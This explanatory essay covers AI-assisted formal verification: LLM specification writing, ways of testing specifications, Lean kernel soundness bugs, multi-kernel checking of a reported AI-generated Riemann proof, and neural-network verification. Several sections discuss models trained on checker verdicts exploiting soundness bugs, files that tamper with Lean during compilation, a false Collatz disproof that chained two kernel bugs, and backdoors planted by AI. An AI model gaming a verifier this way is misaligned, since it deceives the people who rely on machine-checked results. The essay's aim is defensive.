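Other studies report very different success rates. LeetProof wrote specifications for 188 single-function exercises from VERINA, and its developers judged that only five specifications departed from the exercise. They proved 150 equivalent to VERINA's own specifications and compared the rest by hand. These tasks are much easier than real bug reports because the description covers everything the function should do and there are no other functions to overlook. For whole projects, Ma and colleagues cite the CodeSpecBench benchmark, on which the best model passed 20.2% of the time.

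In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that LLMs score low even on simple exercises. They gave six models 164 small Python programs with descriptions and asked for specifications in Rocq. One exercise is to sort only the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. For 5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2, the correct result is 2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5. The specification needs three clauses: the numbers at those positions are in order, all the others stay where they were, and the output is a permutation of the input.

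Yang and colleagues tested each specification by inserting known pairs of inputs and outputs. Each exercise had an average of about 756 correct pairs and ten wrong ones. A model then had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts every correct pair. If the model could prove that the specification accepts a wrong pair, the specification failed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed on 28.05% of the exercises, GPT-5 on 15.24% and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 1.22%.

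These figures depend on the prover's ability as much as on the quality of the specifications. The same prover could show that expert-written specifications for the same exercises accept all the correct pairs in only 30.49% of cases. By this measure, Gemini's specifications were nearly as good as the experts'. The wrong pairs had no effect on any model's score, since every specification that passed the first test also passed the second. However, the second test required only the prover's judgement, not a proof, that a specification rejects a wrong pair, so a mistaken judgement would have let a weak specification through. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of their failures were errors in Rocq's syntax, which newer models probably make less often.

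Help Net Security reports an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known logic bugs. In one method, Claude tried to prove informally, without a proof assistant, that the code obeyed its rules. It found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. The comparison favours the second condition, because each supplied rule was the one that the bug broke, and so pointed towards it. Even so, the result suggests that Claude was limited by not knowing the rules rather than by its ability to reason about the code. Anthropic's researchers name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as the remaining challenge.

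Models are improving at this. When reviewing code without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory accounts for part of the increase, but the number found still rose from none to five among the nine bugs that no model could recall.

### Trying wrong programs

One way to test a specification is to give the verifier a program known to be wrong. If the verifier accepts it, the specification is too weak. For sorting, a function that returns the empty list would have shown that the first postcondition was too weak. In 2024, Endres and colleagues used this idea to judge postconditions written by language models, measuring how well they rejected buggy behaviour.

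When someone is repairing a bug, the faulty program can be used to test the specification. Ma and colleagues accepted a specification only if the original, faulty code failed to verify against it. They also had auditors write other candidates, some correct and some wrong, which gave 16,118 programs across the three verifiers. The correct candidates help detect specifications that are too strong, such as one that rejects a sorting function merely because it uses a different algorithm.

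Mutation testing produces wrong programs automatically. A tool changes one operator at a time in a correct program, for example turning `<` into `>`, and runs the verifier on each changed version, called a mutant. If a mutant still verifies, the specification may be missing something, or the change may be harmless. The program for the Matplotlib issue moves the left side of the box when a point lies further left. Replacing `<` with `≤` in that comparison gives the same box. This is presumably why Ma and colleagues require most mutants to fail, but not all.

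Neither method helps much with unfaithful specifications. Mutating a function that sorts the list on the screen will not reveal that the specification omits the exported file. Auditors can write a program that leaves out the file, but only if they know that the file matters. If they have misunderstood the request in the same way as the specification's author, they will label the wrong program as correct.

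### Running the specification on examples

A person can also test the specification on an input and its expected output. LeetProof checks that each example's input satisfies the precondition, that the expected output satisfies the postcondition, and that no other output does. For the last check, it tries random outputs and slightly altered versions of the expected one, such as a list with an element deleted. For the list 1, 2, 3 in the rotation task, it found that the weak postcondition accepts "false" as well as "true".

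In a day on a laptop, these checks found 13 faulty reference specifications in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER. Finding the 13 took nine minutes, whereas comparing VERINA's specifications with new ones by formal proof took about eight hours and brought the total to 16. But Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of CLEVER's specifications. Many of those errors affect only inputs that a typical example doesn't include, such as division by zero. The checks also missed LeetProof's own three incorrect specifications, which were too strict only in rare cases that no example covered.

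The third check assumes that each input has a single correct output. If a program sorts orders by date, the check would report an error whenever two orders share a day, and someone would have to decide whether that matters.

A specification is easier to check against examples if it can run. One could specify sorting by writing a simple, slow sorting function and requiring the fast one to give the same output. Yang and colleagues found that about 40% of the experts' specifications, and a similar share of the strongest models' specifications, used recursive functions that Rocq can execute. When they banned such functions, the specifications became longer and the proofs harder.

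But the slow function may itself contain a bug, which the proof would then force the fast function to reproduce. A model asked to write the fast function can also just call the slow one, as happened in Tan's training experiments. CLEVER rules out executable specifications for this reason. Many useful statements also can't be run, because checking a claim about every whole number would require a computer to try infinitely many cases.

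### Comparing code, text and specification

Clover, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether a function's code, documentation and Dafny specification agree. According to Ma and colleagues, it accepts the result only if all three are consistent with one another.

Comparing the code, specification and documentation helps because a mistake often affects only one of them. If the documentation states that a function sorts a list but the specification requires only an ordered output, comparing them should reveal that the specification doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input. A verifier can compare the code with the specification, but the documentation is in English, so comparing it with either one requires a language model.

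The weakness is that the documentation, code and specification may all come from the same misunderstanding. If a user wants the newest orders first but the model assumes oldest first, it can write all three so that they agree with each other and are still wrong. Using a different model to write each one would reduce this risk, though not if the request itself is misleading.

### Asking people

A person can check a specification by reading it. Kleppmann expects this to be the main task left for people, and it is less work than reading a proof. For small repairs, though, it may be more work than reading the code. The Nagini version of the benchmark by Ma and colleagues has on average 29 lines of specification for every 21 lines of executable code. They had too many specifications to check them all by hand, but report that the ones they inspected were correct.

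Experts make mistakes too, as the faults in VERINA and CLEVER show, and their time is expensive. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for 164 short exercises.

A quicker approach is to have an agent propose the properties and ask people only about apparent violations. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that reads a Python library's code and documentation, infers properties it should have, and tests them on generated inputs. People reviewed a selection of its bug reports and found 56% valid. A report can be invalid because the agent inferred a property that the library doesn't guarantee, so reviewers also check the agent's reading of the documentation.

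Even this review takes time. Before Anthropic reported one batch of bugs to the software's maintainers, three experts examined each candidate for an hour on average, and Anthropic discarded any bug that one of them was unsure about. This was more thorough than its ordinary code review because a false report wastes the maintainers' time. The review covered only the highest-priority bugs. A missing property would never have reached the reviewers, who saw only violations of properties already written down.

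### Why intentions can't be verified

A proof connects one formal statement with another, so proving that a specification matches what a person wants would require stating what they want formally. That statement would be a second specification, and it could be wrong too. CLEVER's equivalence proofs have this limitation because they depend on its reference specifications being correct.

Some requirements can't be expressed as preconditions and postconditions. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger Python tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, they couldn't write a suitable specification for 22 of them with any of the three verifiers. Most of those 22 were to rename code or move it to another file. The old and new programs compute the same values, so both satisfy any specification of those values.

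People often haven't fully decided what they want a program to do. Someone who asks for a list of names in alphabetical order may never have thought about where Öberg belongs. In Swedish, Ö comes after Z, while German dictionaries treat it like O. Whoever writes the specification has to choose one, and analyzing the request can't reveal which is right if the person who made it hasn't decided.

People may also disagree about what a program should do. One of the 500 issues concerns a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that returns the thresholds for a curve used to judge classifiers. The first threshold could be greater than one, and the person who reported this suggested capping it at one. The developers made it infinite instead, and the hidden test requires infinity. A specification based on the report would be reasonable, but a program proved to satisfy it would fail the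 test.

Formal tools can still help people decide what a program should do. Given two candidate specifications, a solver can look for an input on which they differ and show the user both results. A user who sees that the results list two orders from the same day in a different sequence can usually tell at once whether the sequence matters, even if they would never have thought to mention it. But the solver finds only differences between the candidates, so if both leave out the exported file, it won't reveal the omission.

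## Whether the checker can be relied on

Even a faithful specification is of little use if a soundness bug makes the kernel accept a false proof. Someone who can use such a bug to prove 1 = 0 can prove anything, for instance that a program which always returns zero divides `x` by `y` correctly.

For decades these bugs did little harm. Most involved strange definitions that nobody writes by accident, and people who wanted to know whether their theorem was true had no reason to look for them. Training a language model on the checker's verdict changes this, because exploiting a bug earns the same reward as finding a proof. Models also write proofs that are too long to read. A reader would probably notice a strange definition in three pages but could easily miss it in millions of lines.

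### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeta function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines instead of a conventional paper. Reading the library at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

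Alpöge does not claim to understand all of the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", so confidence in the proof had to come from checking it by machine. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

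Human referees would not necessarily have done better. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998, and twelve referees worked on it for four years before saying they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a machine-checked version, finished in 2014, which took about 20 work-years according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

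The certification followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week before Alpöge's announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asked whether the Lean statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Buzzard was writing about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, around 45% of which included some Lean code. He disagreed both with people who thought the Lean code settled the matter and with those who thought Lean's bugs made it worthless.

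### From compiling to independent kernels

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of the checks he ran at MIT. They form layers, each of which can catch something that the layers before it miss:

| Check | What it can catch | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the library | Steps that Lean rejects | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
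| List the axioms used | Placeholders and added assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorem with a trusted statement | An altered theorem | All five main theorems matched |
| Replay the proof in a separate process | Code that interferes with Lean during compilation | Lean's kernel accepted every file |
| Run an independent kernel | Errors in Lean's own kernel | nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche accepted the proof |

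When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory compiling it. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic had given him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of his computer, because a Lean file can run its own programs while Lean compiles it.

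Such programs can change what later commands mean or tamper with Lean's files on disk, so a message that a proof has passed is only as trustworthy as the process that printed it. Lean can also display a wrong result without any tampering. Trail of Bits used a fault in a library function outside the kernel to get Lean 4.33.1 to mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

The list of axioms shows everything that a theorem assumes without proof. Mathematicians who work in Lean normally use three: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and one can treat equivalent objects as a single object. Any `sorry` or extra assumption in a proof appears in the list as a further axiom. Sutherland also confirmed that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition in the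 library.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, combines several of these checks. Leonardo de Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describe how it starts from a challenge file, in which `sorry` stands for whatever is missing. For the division program, the challenge would contain the precondition and postcondition but not the program or its proof. The model returns a solution file with the gaps filled in. Comparator compiles this file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the theorem is the one in the challenge and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs a kernel in a new process to check the exported proof. The export contains definitions, statements and proof terms but no executable code, so no code from the model runs alongside the kernel.

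The export of the Riemann proof is about 62 GB. nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads. con-leche, a newer checker whose developers have proved that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Some checkers had trouble for harmless reasons. lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, hit its step limit in five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so it gave no verdict, which should not be counted as a pass.

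The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. In Sutherland's run, the official kernel's check of the export and the full Comparator run had not finished by the log's 22 November update, because the kernel uses only one thread. This gap is small, since the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file by the other route.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the proof. But he published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, so anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the work. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

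By early December nobody had reported a flaw. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The institute's rules, which date from before AI could write proofs, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was excited by the result but noted that no human fully understands the proof yet.

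### Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement

For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison was easy because Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of it, which experts had examined long before Alpöge's proof existed. Such definitions are easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

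No one could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, and so is a theorem that differs from the one announced. Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. A kernel would correctly accept that code, and a careless reader would conclude that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

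Some formal statements are too long to check by eye. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, which a model wrote, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This argument is reasonable here because, if the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But it fails if a definition is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

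Theorems about software resemble Axiom's more than Alpöge's. Nobody had a trusted one-line definition of what libsignal should do, and the theorem about it depends on agent-written definitions of Arm instructions. Comparator can confirm that a model has not changed the theorem in the challenge file, but people still have to examine the file itself.

### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, searched proof assistants for soundness bugs. It found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Within six months, people working with newer models had found several in Lean's kernel too.

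Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that the bug did not affect Comparator.

The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the unproved claim that a simple loop always stops. He had produced it with the help of AI, and it contained no `sorry`. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had also tested lean-zip, reduced it to a short proof of falsehood and reported the bug. The timeline comes from skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes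 de Moura's account at length. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data-type definitions. Lean's front end, which translates what users write, does check that part, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. But a program inside the file could send the definition straight to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator offered no protection when it used only Lean's kernel, because the bad definition survived the export and the kernel accepted it again.

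nanoda did not have this bug. It accepted the proof because of an unrelated error of its own, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey had fixed a week before the Lean bug came to light. The false proof was constructed so that one expression got past both errors. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

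Lean's developers then searched the kernel themselves. The August release repaired three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) states that one of them affected Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to a proof of falsehood, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

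- The kernel stored earlier answers to save time, and in rare cases the stored answers made its verdict depend on the order of the questions.
- A test treated a case that it could not decide as harmless, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard.
- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory. The midpoint function has an overflow too, as did the runtime bug that turned up in the tests of lean-zip.

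All three require deliberately constructed input. They are very unlikely to affect a mathematician or programmer who writes an honest proof in Lean, and none of the 2026 bugs gives a reason to doubt the ordinary theorems in Mathlib. But all three matter to anyone who accepts proofs from a model trained to produce proofs that pass the checker.

The sequence also shows how quickly a search that finds no bugs can go out of date. The March search was evidence that Opus 4.6 could not break Lean's kernel under those conditions, but the kernel already contained at least some of the bugs that stronger models found later. A September search that found nothing would have the same limit. Fast repairs help only users who install them, and a proof accepted by a faulty version needs to be checked again with the repaired one. The Riemann proof was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, the version before the September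 release, so checks with later tools add evidence beyond that compilation.

### Why two checkers can fail together

According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, cross-checking works because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. How much protection this gives depends on how unlikely it is. For a false proof, the chance that checkers A and B both accept it is

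P(A and B accept) = P(A accepts) · P(B accepts, given that A accepts)

Suppose that each checker on its own would accept one false proof in a thousand. The second factor then makes a large difference:

| Relation between the checkers | Chance that B accepts what A accepts | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Some faults in common | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
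| The same code in the faulty part | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The bugs of 2026 include examples of the last two rows. lean4lean also had the Collatz bug because its author had translated the relevant part of the official kernel. Translating code into another language removes some errors, such as memory corruption, but keeps errors of reasoning. In September, nanoda accepted the false proof based on the undecided case, although Bailey had written the checker separately. People who implement the same rules can misread the same difficult passage or take the same shortcut.

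Checkers may also share underlying software. The September memory bug affected the official kernel but not kernels built without Lean's runtime. lean4lean and con-leche are compiled with Lean, so an unknown error in the runtime could affect both. nanoda does not depend on the runtime, so its check of the Riemann proof is especially valuable.

Every kernel for Lean also implements the same logic. If that logic contained a contradiction, even a kernel with no bugs would accept a proof of a false statement. As reassurance, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the related logic would then become a contradiction in set theory, which most mathematicians consider very unlikely.

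The formula assumes that false proofs arrive more or less at random, so the probabilities should not be multiplied when a model is searching for a proof that the checkers will accept. Once the model has a bug in each checker, it can try to combine them in one proof, and if it succeeds, both checkers will almost certainly accept that proof even though the bugs are unrelated. The false Collatz proof combined bugs in this way. A second kernel still makes the search harder, because the model needs two bugs that fit into the same proof.

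Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs. That is right, unless the logic itself contains a contradiction. A false proof would have to exploit bugs in nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, and also get past con-leche, whose developers have a proof that this should be impossible. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka. That estimate seems fair for this proof, but few proofs about software receive so many checks within two days.

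### More kernels or smaller ones

After the Collatz episode, de Moura wrote that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. He added that users must keep both up to date. Lean's developers have promised to invest in more independent kernels, testing and internal checks. Since September, for example, the official kernel has checked the rules it generates for each new data type. In his slides, de Moura calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety and warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut".

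Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, would rather put less into the kernel. He responded to the false disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that someone might find a very serious new one tomorrow. But the Collatz bug was in the code for data types defined in terms of other data types, which Lean's kernel handles directly. In Isabelle's main logic, ordinary code outside the kernel builds each new type from simpler notions, and the kernel checks every step, as it does with tactics.

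Several of the repairs made in 2026 concerned data-type definitions, which supports Paulson on this point. A smaller kernel would not have prevented the overflow in the runtime, though. Because it would do less itself, proofs would also need more steps and take longer to check. That matters for a library with 1.5 million declarations, some of which involve heavy computation. Lean's existing proofs also rely on the current rules, so moving data types out of the kernel would be a large change.

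The two proposals complement each other. Several independent kernels are easier to write if each one is small, and people who start from a short description of the logic are less likely to copy one another's code. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models is a step in this direction. It translates Lean's data-type definitions into simpler forms that a checker for a simpler logic can examine. It caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from the stored-answers bug. In effect, it gives Lean some of the protection that Paulson wants without changing the official kernel.

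### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256, for charity, on whether a flawed proof would fool the experts. The one who expects it to happen is a formal-methods researcher with about eight years' experience. The other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The first wins if, within a year, someone publishes a Lean proof written by AI that meets these conditions:

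- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on Lean's public forum.
- It turns out to be flawed, either because the theorem is subtly misstated or because the proof exploits a fault in Lean.
- The flaw takes at least 48 hours to find.

Both expect more soundness bugs and expect models to exploit them. The researcher points out that companies will train heavily on theorem proving because it is one of the best sources of automatic rewards, and that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He adds that attacks can exploit things nobody thought to defend, including the physics of memory chips.

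His opponent thinks that such a proof will be easy to expose once people start looking. The export is inert, so they can load it safely and examine every definition in several ways. One simple test is to turn a suspicious definition back into ordinary source code and give it to Lean again. The false Collatz proof fails this test because the front end rejects the definition that the kernel accepted. Code that bypasses Lean's normal checks also tends to be distinctive enough to find with a text search. He is less confident about catching misstated theorems, or exploits that could be spread over many harmless-looking places in a very long proof.

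The Collatz disproof was a poor test of this disagreement. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, so a sudden refutation made people look for the trick, and reviewers found it. But mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so that result gave them no reason for suspicion. More than 48 hours have passed since its release, and if someone found a fault in it now, the researcher would probably win the bet.

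Theorems about programs also sound plausible, since people expect careful verification to succeed. Unlike a theorem about the zeta function, though, anyone can test them by running the program. If a library crashes on an input that the theorem covers, the proof, the checker or the model of the machine is wrong, and the input gives a place to start looking for the error. But a fuzzer will rarely find such an input if the program misbehaves only in cases hidden by an AI model, as with a deliberately planted backdoor.

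## Programs that contain neural networks

Hidden faults are even harder to rule out when a program contains a neural network. A reviewer can read ordinary code line by line, but a network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do on every input. The earlier sections covered networks that generate proofs, while this one covers proving programs correct when networks are part of them.

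Such a proof can have three different subjects. For a car that recognises stop signs, the theorems might be:

| Subject of the proof | Possible theorem |
|---|---|
| The code that trains or runs the network | The training code computes derivatives correctly |
| The function that the trained network computes | No small change to this photograph changes the answer |
| The program that calls the network | The car never exceeds 50 km/h, whatever the network's answer |

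None of these theorems implies either of the others.

### The code that trains a network

Training code repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. A bug in this code is hard to notice because the network may still learn, but less well, and noisy data or a poor design has the same effect. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes a model whose training kept failing in Theano, a library then almost ten years old. Theano's developers needed several experiments just to agree that the cause was probably a bug.

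Selsam and his co-authors wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean. It handles models that use random numbers, and its main theorem states that the gradients it samples are correct on average. They explain the method with a smaller example, the function log(1 + eˣ). If a programmer thinks the derivative is 1/(1 + eˣ), Lean's tactics reduce the correctness theorem to the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false for every x except 0. The right side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the mistake. Selsam and his co-authors found two mistakes in their own code while proving a faster version of Certigrad correct.

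Their first draft relied on axioms that were false because they omitted conditions, such as the existence of certain integrals. Even an axiom as simple as x/x = 1 lets one prove that 0 = 1 if it omits the condition that x is not 0. When they corrected the axioms, the main theorem needed two more preconditions, but the code did not change.

The proof is about real numbers. To run Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and used an unverified C++ library for the matrix arithmetic. On a small image model, Certigrad took 7% longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through the data.

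*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a newer Lean system meant to close some of these gaps. People usually train a network in one program and export a copy for a verifier. If the export changes how the network pads an image, for example, the proof is about a different network. TorchLean uses a single description of the network for running it, computing its derivatives and proving bounds on its output. Its main theorem about training states that the derivatives are correct for any network built from operations whose own derivative rules have been proved.

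Lean's kernel can't check proofs about Lean's built-in floating-point arithmetic, so George and colleagues also defined 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with this version and 0.015 seconds in the usual software. For speed, TorchLean can run on graphics processors instead, but then the user has to trust code that the theorems do not cover.

Even a complete proof of the training code would not guarantee a good network, since correct training on bad data gives bad results.

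### Robustness as a contract

When training ends, the weights are fixed and the network is simply a function from numbers to numbers. One can therefore write a Hoare triple for it. The most common one is about robustness. Let x be a particular photograph of a stop sign, as a list of pixel values, and let N be the network:

{every value in x′ is within ε of the same value in x} c := N(x′) {c = "stop sign"}

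If ε is 2/255, each colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale may change by at most 2. The postcondition is precise because it refers only to the network's output.

The triple covers infinitely many images, but all of them are near x. George and colleagues certified such triples for a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 318 of 360 test images, with ε = 0.02. The classifier labeled 349 of the 360 unaltered images correctly. A new image has a guarantee only if it lies within ε of one of the 318.

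### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to prove robustness is to compute a range for every number in the network. For example, a network might have two inputs and one hidden layer. Most such networks use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged.

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
s  = h₁ − h₂ − 1
```

The answer is "stop sign" if s > 0. For the input (2, 1), the hidden values are 3 and 1, so s = 1. Now let both inputs vary by ε:

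| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| x₂ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| h₁ | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| s, from the intervals | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| s, true range | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

For ε = 0.1, the intervals prove that s stays positive. For ε = 0.3, the property is still true, but the intervals don't prove it. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.7, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2.3, although x₁ can't have both values at once. When s is computed exactly, x₁ cancels out, and s = 2x₂ − 1 for all these inputs.

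This error grows with depth. Suppose a network applies the hidden layer again and again, replacing each pair (a, b) by (a + b, a − b) with a ReLU around each. Starting near (2, 1), the ReLUs never have to cut anything off, and every two layers simply double both numbers, from (2, 1) through (3, 1) to (4, 2). With ε = 0.01, the first number has these ranges:

| Layers | True range | Range from intervals |
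|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.98 to 4.02 | 3.96 to 4.04 |
| 4 | 7.96 to 8.04 | 7.84 to 8.16 |
| 10 | 63.68 to 64.32 | 53.76 to 74.24 |

The computed range is twice too wide after two layers, four times after four and 32 times after ten.

One remedy is to split the input ranges. For ε = 0.3, splitting the range of x₁ at 2 gives two smaller problems, and in each the intervals prove that s is at least 0.1. But halving the range of every pixel value in a photograph would create far too many cases.

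Another remedy, CROWN, bounds each value by linear formulas in the inputs instead of by fixed numbers, so that terms like x₁ can cancel. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative still causes some error. If its input z lies between −1 and 3, for instance, the best straight line above it is 3(z + 1)/4, which equals 0.75 at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. The line below can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a version called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

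George and colleagues tried 30 robustness problems for handwritten digits in Lean, proving none with intervals and six with CROWN. An external α-CROWN program found bounds that would settle 13. The Lean runs used built-in floating-point numbers, so their results are less certain than a proof that the kernel has checked.

### Why some networks defeat every method

A verifier can decide any robustness question about a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic, whereas no algorithm can decide every Hoare triple. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0. For each combination of these behaviors, the question reduces to linear inequalities, so the verifier has finitely many cases to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

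No known method avoids this growth for all networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether a permitted input can lead to a given kind of output is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that this remains true when every neuron uses ReLU. A fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others that have none known, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists.

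This is because a small network can encode a logical puzzle. Let inputs a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The expression ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the statement "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 if it is true. ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Combining such expressions gives a network with one hidden layer whose outputs are all 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Deciding whether the outputs can all be 0 therefore also decides whether the puzzle has a solution.

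Hardness results concern the worst case. A yearly competition for network verifiers includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe that competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. In 2025 it had 16 groups, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

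The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with splitting. Its results varied a great deal between groups:

| Subject | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
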